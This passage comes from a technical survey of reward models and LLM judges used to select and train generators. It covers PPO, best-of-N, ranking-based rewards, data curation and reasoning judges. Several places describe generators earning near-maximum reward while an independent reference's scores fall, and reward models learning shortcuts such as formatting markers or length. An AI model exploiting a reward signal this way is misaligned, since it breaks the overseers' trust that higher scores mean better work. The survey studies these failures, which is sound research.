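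The clearest comparison is among three reward models trained on the same data with the same learning rate and number of passes. One started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Llama-based model scored about ten points higher on RewardBench 2, and using it for best-of-N selection gave results one point higher, but using it for PPO training gave results three to four points lower. Both starting models derive from the same pretrained model, so a fairly small difference between them was enough to reverse the ranking under PPO.

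Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. A prompted judge might face the same problem, since it usually comes from a different model family than the generator. Malik and colleagues ran PPO only with scalar reward models that use the generator's tokenizer, so this remains untested.

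### Why selection and training make different demands

Best-of-N limits how much damage an evaluator's mistakes can do. The evaluator can only choose an output that appears among the N candidates, so selection can make any output at most N times more likely. Suppose the evaluator greatly overrates a kind of answer that the generator writes once in 100,000 attempts. With 16 candidates, the user will see such an answer at most 16 times in 100,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because once the generator has written the answer and received a high reward, each update can make it more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, which slows this process but doesn't eliminate it.

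The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues falls between these cases. The reward models scored answers from the original Llama once, before training began, and never scored answers from the model as it changed.

A shift in the outputs during training could also explain why it matters which model the reward model was built from. The Llama-based reward models were very good at choosing among the original Tulu answers, so those answers can't have been too unfamiliar for them to judge. They probably started to misjudge answers as PPO changed them. A reward model built from the generator may stay accurate for longer because it represents text in a similar way, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

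Training also uses more of the information in the scores than best-of-N selection, which depends only on which answer scores highest. Best-of-N makes the same choice from scores of 9, 2 and 1 as from scores of 9, 8.9 and 1, but reinforcement learning would strongly discourage the second answer if it scored 2 and encourage it if it scored 8.9. Malik and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training independently of its accuracy.

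Best-of-N can still become less accurate when the evaluator has too many candidates to choose from. On answers from Claude 3 Haiku to the five correctness tests, Frick and colleagues found that InternLM2-7B-Reward's picks were right 56.5% of the time at the best number of candidates for each test, but 46.2% with all 32. A larger set is more likely to include a bad answer that the evaluator overrates.

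### Reasoning judges in reinforcement learning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether a judge that reasons in writing gives better rewards than one that gives a score immediately. Their reference evaluator, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference evaluator's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

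The finished judges provided the rewards for training three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b periodically scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement with the reference and 0 is chance level.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores by the end of training |
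|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | Rose strongly |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | Rose strongly |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Fell |

Agreement with the reference, measured in advance, did not predict these outcomes. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed as often as the 8B reasoning judge but led to the opposite result. The 4B and 8B reasoning judges with agreement of about 86 also led to opposite results. Every generator earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained it, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed a problem.

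Written reasoning can't fully explain why some judges succeeded, because the judge that learned to reason without examples from the reference also failed. The successful judges seem to have learned to respond to unfamiliar answers as the reference would by imitating its reasoning. This is useful only if the reference is right. Liu and colleagues found that optimisation can raise the scores a judge gives without raising quality, even when the judge is gpt-oss-120b.

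The experiment shows more about how closely one evaluator can substitute for another than about how well either reflects human judgement, because the training used no human labels. The judges without reasoning gave a score without an explanation, as Bradley–Terry reward models do, but they were not Bradley–Terry models. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with reasoning, the evaluator most like an ordinary prompted judge, improved the generators very little.

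### Turning verdicts into training rewards

Many evaluators that answer in text are better at comparing outputs than at scoring them, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each output. A common solution is to compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict "A" as the reward. If the evaluator reasons first, the verdict is usually settled by the end of the reasoning, so this probability is close to 0 or 1 and carries little information. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the verdict probabilities of a generative reward model that rated single answers. Of these, 42.3% were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

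Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), discards the probabilities and counts wins. It has two versions:

- In self-competitive ranking, the evaluator compares all the answers that the generator has written for a prompt with one another. An answer's reward is proportional to the number of other answers it beats.
- In anchor-guided ranking, the evaluator compares each new answer with a fixed set of answers from an earlier version of the generator. The reward is proportional to the number of these anchors it beats.

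Suppose four answers beat three, two, one and none of the others. With 0.1 points per win, their rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

The four advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

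Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To reduce random errors, Wang and colleagues can repeat each comparison eight times and take a majority vote. They then build a ranking by accepting the most lopsided results first and dropping any later result that would complete a cycle.

#### What the ranking gained

Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same HelpSteer3 preferences, then used them to train a generator built from the same Llama model. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are chat benchmarks scored by language models, and MATH-500 has checkable answers.

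| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative, self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative, anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
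| Generative, anchor-guided with eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

The generative model was little better than the scalar one when it used verdict probabilities, and slightly worse on two of these three tests, but it led on all three when it used ranking. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. In a test with smaller reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many comparisons as RRC, and it reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for self-competitive ranking.

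The advantage over the scalar model is harder to interpret because the generative model, unlike the scalar model, also learned from the annotators' written explanations. Wang and colleagues also did not try converting the scalar model's scores into ranks, which might provide some of the gain without a generative model. No people rated the resulting answers.

Once cycles are removed, self-competitive ranking always gives four answers rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whether the best one wins narrowly or easily. These rewards show only the order of the answers, although Wang and colleagues argue that their rewards reflect how much better one answer is than another. Anchors can convey the size of a gap, since two similar answers will beat a similar number of them. However, if all the generator's answers to a prompt beat every anchor, the rewards become equal and training on that prompt stops.

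Anchors save comparisons only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as new answers, although the paper also presents them as the more efficient option. Comparing m new answers with one another takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, while comparing them with n anchors takes m × n. In the main experiment, m and n were both eight, so self-competitive ranking needed 28 comparisons and anchor-guided ranking needed 64. The shorter training time with anchors must therefore have another cause.

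### Cost per judgement

Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge that reasons has to write out its reasoning one token at a time. Liu and colleagues varied how much their 8B judges wrote:

| Average reasoning length (tokens) | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 |
| 200 | 86.0 |
| 982 | 89.3 |

The last step uses almost five times as much text and raises agreement by 3.3 points. Hosting the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as training the generator.

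Comparing outputs in pairs multiplies the cost. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) describes a thorough procedure in which the judge sees every pair in both orders, and each output gets half a point if the two verdicts conflict. The following figures are for choosing the best of 16 outputs, assuming 982 tokens of reasoning per judgement:

| Method | Judgements | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
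| Scalar reward model | 16 | 0 |
| Judge rates each output | 16 | About 16,000 |
| Knockout tournament, both orders | 30 | About 29,000 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 | About 236,000 |

The last method may be practical for a single important choice, but training requires many more judgements. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, each reward model scored 128,000 answers. A judge that wrote 982 tokens of reasoning before rating each answer would have written about 126 million tokens. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with one that scored answers separately, and they did not try training with the pairwise judge on a larger scale.

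### Ties and score resolution

Rating each output separately is the way to use a judge that takes the least compute, but it produces many ties. Malik and colleagues noticed that prompted judges often gave several of the four candidates the same rating out of ten. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), about 67% of the pairwise comparisons based on a judge's ratings were ties. If several outputs tie for first place, the choice among them is random. In GRPO, a group of answers with identical rewards provides no training signal for the generator.

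The same study shows that a judge can seem accurate overall but still choose poorly between answers. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the true scores across all prompts and answers, but its choices captured only 21% of the possible gain over random selection. If random selection gave an average quality of 50 and perfect selection gave 70, this judge would reach about 54. Much of a correlation like this can come from recognising that some prompts get better answers than others, which doesn't help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

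Averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, can break many ties. Suppose a judge's most likely rating for both A and B is 8, with a probability of 0.6. For A, it gives 9 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.1. For B, it gives 9 a probability of 0.1 and 7 a probability of 0.3. The average ratings are 8.2 and 7.8, so A wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such averages work better than the single most likely rating, mainly because of ties. Liu and colleagues also used them for their training rewards.

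Written reasoning makes this averaging less effective because it narrows the spread of probabilities, much as it did in the generative reward model that Wang and colleagues measured. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* therefore recommends that judges skip the reasoning, with small judges rating outputs separately and large ones comparing them. Averaging also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

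A scalar reward model almost never gives two outputs the same score, but small differences in score may not reflect any difference in quality. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good evaluator should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with smaller differences among the correct ones. Skywork's best scalar model scored 81.2 on this domain, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would do no harm in best-of-N, since either answer is fine, but in reinforcement learning it could train the generator to answer "red" every time.

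## Remedies that change the training data

If a reward model judges a task badly because its preference pairs don't cover that task, better pairs should help. Developers have enlarged and cleaned general preference collections, gathered labels for the target task, and reduced the influence of pairs from which models learn shortcuts. All of these changes can raise benchmark scores. It is harder to show that they improve judgments on tasks missing from the training data, because most text benchmarks test chat, mathematics, code and safety, which general collections usually cover.

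### A large general collection with human checks

*Skywork-Reward-V2* starts from 40 million public preference pairs taken from more than 40 sources. Over 99% contain prompts or answers written by language models. The developers clean the collection in two stages. The first has eight rounds and covers about a million pairs:

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, which qualities the user probably wants, and a guideline for judging it.
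2. People check some of the pairs against these guidelines. They can use search engines and consult language models, but they make the final decision.
3. The developers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on the human-checked pairs.
4. They look for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model finds difficult. A human-checked pair that it gets wrong brings in eight similar pairs, while one that it gets right with a probability of 0.9 brings in only one.
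5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage disagrees with a pair's label, language models judge the pair again. The developers also train a second reward model only on human-checked pairs. They keep a pair if its label agrees with the second model and with either the first-stage model or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs remain.

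The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

| Evaluator | Average |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 |
| Ensemble of the judges used for labelling | 86.0 |
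| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 88.6 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o, and the Qwen-based 8B model is almost nine points ahead of it, but GPT-4o is an old judge. The ensemble of judges that helped to label the data is level with the standard Llama-based model. Only the experimental 40M version, which also learns from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, beats the ensemble on average, and the ensemble still leads on the two benchmarks with checkable answers. The pipeline largely transfers the judges' ability to a small model that needs only one pass per answer.

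The new data matters, since the old and new Llama models in the table share a base model but differ by almost 17 points. Gemma 2 9B shows a similar gain. According to *Patterning in Practice*, it averages 66.9% on RM-Bench after training on Skywork's 2024 data and 86.1% after training on the V2 data.

#### Quantity or curation?

The developers tested an early version of the collection with and without curation. These are average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight rounds of the first stage:

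| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that human guidance adds eight to nine points, but that comparison includes the reversed pairs. With filtering alone, the benefit is about five points.

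How people labelled the pairs also mattered. In a smaller experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had written descriptions of each pair, the average rose to 72.1, and with the full protocol of guidelines and tools it reached 74.2. Most of the human contribution therefore came from careful checking against stated criteria. Such checking suits benchmarks on which one answer is demonstrably better. It may help less with taste in fiction, especially as annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better.

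Combining existing datasets does not replace curation. A reward model trained on all the public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset. Of these models, the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes best predicted other Arena votes, but it averaged only 61.7 across the seven benchmarks.

#### Overlap with the benchmarks

Skywork's 2024 collection originally contained prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, which could have inflated scores on that benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the collection's second version left out the 4,957 pairs with overlapping prompts. After their removal, the Llama-based model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, so the overlap probably hadn't inflated it much.

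For V2, the developers removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. A later check for runs as short as five, in the answers as well as the prompts, found no real contamination. Text matching can miss paraphrased or translated questions. It also leaves in pairs that resemble the benchmarks without copying them, so the tests may still be close to the training distribution.

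#### Does the gain reach new tasks?

The seven benchmarks can't settle this because they mostly test the larger categories in the collection. The developers estimate that information seeking makes up 40.4% of the collection, coding 32.7%, mathematics 7.5% and creative writing 4.1%. Over 95% of the pairs are in English.

Even good results on stories wouldn't prove that the model can judge an unfamiliar task, because its training data may already include many stories. If creative writing has the same share of the curated pairs, it accounts for about a million of them, more than 20 times the size of the Reddit training set in *LitBench*. It is encouraging that the Qwen-based 8B model tied with a much larger judge on stated style preferences, but requests for a particular style are probably common in the collection too. The evidence best supports the conclusion that careful curation makes a reward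 model more reliable across the broad range of tasks its data covers.

### Human labels for image editing

*EditReward* describes the opposite approach, collecting labels for a single task. Its data starts with 9,557 editing instructions, each with a source image, and well over half come from one benchmark, EmuEdit. For each instruction, the researchers generated 12 edits and had an annotator score seven of them. The paper's introduction gives the number of editing models as seven, but its description of the method names only six.

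Annotators scored each edit from 1 to 4 on instruction following and, separately, on visual quality. Instruction following covers whether the edit is accurate and complete and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Visual quality covers realistic light and shadows, visible flaws and general appeal. One annotator scored each training image. Agreement was somewhat higher for instruction following than for visual quality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 versus 0.60).

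Seven edits per instruction make 21 possible pairs, so 9,557 instructions give about 200,700 pairs, which matches the dataset's stated size of over 200,000. The preference pairs therefore seem to come from about 67,000 individually scored images. They contain less independent information than 200,000 separate human comparisons would.

#### Training with uncertain scores

The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or MiMo-VL-7B. They replaced the usual single reward with a normal distribution for each of two dimensions, with its own mean and variance. Training averages the two means and uses the variances to estimate how likely people are to prefer one edit over another. High variance moves this probability towards 50%, so the model can represent uncertainty about which edit people prefer. Separate output layers for the two dimensions scored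 64.0% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 60.2% for a shared layer.

Some pairs of edits tie overall because one edit follows the instruction better and the other looks better. The researchers enter each such pair twice, with opposite labels, and argue that this teaches the model about trade-offs. Since the loss uses the combined score, the more direct effect of entering the pair twice is to push the two edits towards equal scores.

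#### Results

ImagenHub figures in the table are rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. The others are accuracies in percent.

| Evaluator | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | ImagenHub | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 40.5 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 29.8 |
| EditReward on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.0 | 59.5 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, prompted | 57.9 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 31.2 |
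| EditReward on MiMo-VL-7B | 65.7 | 63.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 59.6 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 37.8 |

The researchers built EditReward-Bench themselves, and three annotators labelled each group of edits. An evaluator must rank two, three or four edits correctly, and one wrong pair makes the whole answer wrong. On groups of four, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 3.4% to 10.8%, while GPT-5 scored 12.8%.

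The gains on the three outside benchmarks show that the training carries over to new images and instructions. The gains were larger when the prompted base model was weaker. On GenAI-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained more than 23 points, but the stronger MiMo-VL-7B gained only eight.

More data of the same kind added little. Increasing the training set from 130,000 to 200,000 pairs and splitting the ties raised GenAI-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the EditReward-Bench score by one point. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

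They also ran what they call an out-of-distribution test, with 253 pairs of edits to text and 185 pairs of style changes. EditReward scored 46.8%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o. The source photographs were new, but the training data already included both kinds of edit, such as replacing the word "NIPS" with "CVPR" and turning a picture into a woodblock print. The test therefore doesn't show that training on some kinds of edit helps with others.

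EditReward makes two recurring mistakes that suggest its limits. It sometimes gives high scores to oversaturated images, and it can fail to penalise damage to the background when the requested change succeeds. The second mistake occurs even though EditReward's annotation guidelines penalise unrequested changes, and it is consistent with the model's poor result on the visual-consistency pairs in *GEditBench v2*.

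The reward model was still useful for selecting training data. The researchers used it to score 46,000 editing examples and fine-tuned an open editor, Step1X-Edit, on the 20,000 that scored highest. GPT-4o rated the editor's output for English instructions at 7.09 out of 10, compared with 6.78 after training on all the examples and 6.44 before fine-tuning. For Chinese instructions, the editor trained on the selected data scored 7.00, hardly different from the original editor's 6.98. The researchers did not compare this selection with 20,000 random examples or with a prompted judge's selection.

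### Widening coverage across tasks and languages

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains human labels for several kinds of task. Of its 40,476 samples, 46% are general chat, 12% science and technology, 22% code and 20% conversations in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience for code and fluency for the other languages. Three to five people judged each sample, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely.

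They trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different parts of the data. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and code (English) | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
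| Everything | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |

The model trained on everything scored 68.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.7% for the English model, and did worse than the multilingual model on RM-Bench. Wider coverage can therefore lower accuracy if the parts of a dataset teach different preferences. The percentages imply that JudgeBench has about 350 pairs, so the drop there is only 17 pairs, but the result doesn't support simply adding more tasks.

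The multilingual model did well on RM-Bench, which is in English, a clear case of preferences carrying over to a language missing from the reward training. It outperformed the English model because style affected its scores less. When a long wrong answer replaced a short wrong one, the English model's accuracy fell by 25 points and the multilingual model's by six. The multilingual data has shorter answers and came from a different annotation company, so language may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues did not compare the models' accuracy in the 13 languages.

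Training data on the right subject may still fail if its labels reward different qualities from the ones being tested. The model trained only on code scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions, below the 68.5% of a model trained only on science. The code annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark tests only correctness. More code pairs labelled under the same instructions wouldn't fix this mismatch in objectives.

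The multilingual reward model had the higher RM-Bench score, but the English one produced the better generator. Wang and colleagues used each to train the same Llama model with reinforcement learning. The Llama model's score on the creative tasks in WildBench rose from 55.5 to 65.0 with the English reward model and to 58.7 with the multilingual one. The language models that grade WildBench may favour long answers, as the English reward model does.

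### Giving less weight to shortcuts

Liu and colleagues try to make better use of existing pairs with DynaCF (June 2026), which checks whether a reward model's preference depends on presentation and gives less weight to pairs where it does.

Before training, fixed rules create several versions of each preferred answer. They remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, tone down confident or flattering phrases, and shorten answers that are much longer than the rejected one. For mathematics and code, stricter rules preserve the content, including every number. The rejected answer stays the same.

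During training, the current reward model scores these versions. The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's:

sensitivity = average absolute change in the margin + μ × share of versions that reverse the preference

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Here μ sets the penalty for a reversal. Suppose the original margin is 1.0 and two rewritten versions give margins of 0.8 and 0.6. The changes are 0.2 and 0.4, so the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If the new margins were 0.4 and −0.2, the average change would be 0.9 and one preference would reverse, so the weight would fall to its minimum of 0.1. Training then multiplies the pair's usual Bradley–Terry loss by this weight.

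The timing of the weight calculation matters because a model's shortcuts develop during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. Updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%.

They trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on other benchmarks, with accuracies in percent:

| Base model | Training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
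|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

As expected, the gains are largest where style favours the wrong answer. They are much smaller elsewhere, particularly for the 8B model. Liu and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, so any loss of in-distribution accuracy is unknown. Results on the easy RM-Bench pairs suggest that the models lost little accuracy where style and quality agree.

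Safety is the closest to a task absent from training, because HelpSteer3 excludes unsafe prompts. DynaCF raised RM-Bench safety accuracy from 80.5% to 88.7% for the 4B model and from 90.2% to 91.3% for the 8B model. Reducing a shortcut may therefore help on a new task where the same shortcut is misleading. However, adding the special rules for mathematics and code added almost four points to the 4B model's safety score, and safety questions don't use those rules, so random variation between training runs could explain part of the gain.

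Even with DynaCF, the 4B model scores only at chance on the hard pairs. Skywork's V2 model with the same base scores 67.9% on them, so a large, carefully curated collection reduces the reliance on style far more than DynaCF does.

### What each remedy requires

DynaCF adds the least computation, at 12% to 13%, but its user must know which features to vary and how to change them without changing the answer's quality. Rules for Markdown won't detect a bias towards oversaturated images. A developer could write a similar test that alters the colours, but only after noticing the problem. The method also can't supply a preference that is missing from the training pairs.

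A developer with a general collection of preference data doesn't have to predict every task, but building one is slow. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. Other developers can reuse the finished models if their task resembles something in the data, so a model trained on a text collection is no use for judging image edits.

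New labels are the best-supported remedy for a task that existing collections don't cover, but each task needs its own. *LitBench* got its labels almost for free from forum votes, while *EditReward* needed trained annotators. The labels must also measure what the developer wants, which HelpSteer3's code labels only partly did.

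## Remedies that add reasoning or stated criteria

Researchers have also tried to give preference-trained evaluators some of a prompted judge's advantages. They train the evaluator to reason before giving a verdict, put the criterion in the evaluator's input, use annotators' reasons as well as their choices, or train on unlabelled outputs first. Most of these methods raise out-of-distribution accuracy, usually by 2 to 7 points when the base model stays the same.

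### Training a judge to write its own criteria

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models, called RM-R1, that first classify each question as chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes and justifies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to the question, then compares the two answers on each criterion. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution.

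In comparing answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It rejected the longer list of symptoms because some, such as vision loss, were not typical of the disease. A version without the first training stage preferred that list for being comprehensive and well organised.

The main models start from Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Training has two stages:

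1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges about 8,700 preference pairs and writes out its reasoning. About a quarter of its explanations reach the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrites those with the right answer in view. The reward model learns to imitate the results.
2. The reward model judges another 64,000 pairs, several times each. A verdict that matches the label earns +1 and any other verdict earns −1. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning behind correct verdicts more likely.

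The reward does not depend on the quality of the rubric or the reasoning, so a correct verdict reached by a lucky guess is rewarded as much as one reached by sound reasoning. Using a strict measure, Wang and colleagues classed the explanation as flawed in 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7B version of RM-R1, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues also removed about 30% of the pairs in Skywork's 2024 preference data, mostly mathematics and code, because the rejected answers contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. An evaluator trained on these pairs could score well by detecting the marker. This shortcut may be one reason why two of Skywork's 2024 scalar models scored only 55% and 61% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions.

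#### Reasoning, data or base model?

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Chen and colleagues trained other versions of the 32B model to give only a verdict. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 realistic scenarios. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Pairs | Reasons before the verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | About 9,000 | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
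| Explanations | About 9,000 | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdicts | All | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Explanations, then verdicts | All | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| RM-R1 | All | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

RM-R1 averages 3.8 points more than the model trained on the same preference pairs with only verdicts, with gains ranging from half a point on RewardBench to seven points on RMB. The gain could come from copying stronger models, because the explanations used in training carry some of Claude's and o3's judgement and the labels don't. But the model that learned from explanations and then stopped writing them kept almost none of the gain, which suggests that the reasoning itself matters.

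Most of the chain-of-rubrics method's improvement on RewardBench came from reinforcement learning rather than from the rubrics. The prompted 32B base model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning without rubrics raised this to 89.5%. Adding rubrics, sorting questions by type and imitating explanations each added another 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is small enough to be noise.

The choice of base model matters at least as much. *S2J* (Sun, Yu et al., 2025) compared two 7B versions of RM-R1 with their prompted base models on four benchmarks. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 66.9% to 71.3%. The version built on a Qwen model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 64.7% to 66.0%, and its accuracy on human preferences fell from 59.8% to 53.5%. Training on verdicts can therefore make a reasoning model better at checkable questions but worse at predicting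 what people like.

Sun and colleagues also found that, across several models, judges gave the wrong verdict on 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve. Their remedy gives half the reward for the verdict and half for the judge's own solution. With 20,000 training pairs, it reached 72.7%, slightly above RM-R1. For subjective tasks, which have no solution to check, the method relies on a Skywork scalar model to score the judge's own answer.

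Scalar models remain competitive at small sizes. On the three benchmarks in the table, the 7B RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5 averages 73.9%, while Skywork's 2024 Llama-based 8B model averages 77.5%. Only the 32B versions of RM-R1 are clearly ahead.

### A failure of verdict-only rewards

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, report stronger evidence against rewarding only the verdict. They trained scalar and reasoning evaluators on the same preference pairs and tested both on similar pairs. Reasoning evaluators trained with standard reinforcement learning did substantially worse than the scalar ones.

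Their own method, BTPO, keeps the reasoning but returns to the Bradley–Terry loss. The evaluator writes several short assessments of each answer separately. After each one, it gives a probability of "Yes" to the question of whether the answer is good, and the average becomes the score:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If the preferred answer has an average score of 0.8 and the rejected answer 0.4, the preference probability is 0.67. As in ordinary scalar training, the pair then gets a weight of 0.33, the probability assigned to the wrong answer. Training makes assessments that lead to a higher score more likely for the preferred answer and less likely for the rejected one. LatentRM similarly rewards reasoning according to how much it helps produce the right ranking.

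| Evaluator | Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) | Following instructions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| RM-R1, fine-tuned on each dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.9 |
| BTPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| Scalar reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| BTPO | Llama-3.2-3B | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| BTPO without the weighting | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

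A 3B scalar model beats the 7B RM-R1 on all three tests, even after RM-R1 trains on the same kind of pairs. However, RM-R1's mathematics score is suspiciously low for a model that solves each problem before judging. Feng and colleagues trained BTPO with a limit of 1,000 tokens, whereas RM-R1 learned to write up to 8,192. If the shorter limit also applied to RM-R1 in testing, the model may have reached it before giving a verdict.

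The test data is also familiar to the scalar model, so BTPO's lead of one to four points over that model is encouraging. This lead doesn't show that BTPO generalises better, though.

### DeepSeek-GRM and repeated judgements

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which also writes its own criteria, called principles. Unlike RM-R1, which picks one of two answers, DeepSeek-GRM can score any number of answers, each from 1 to 10.

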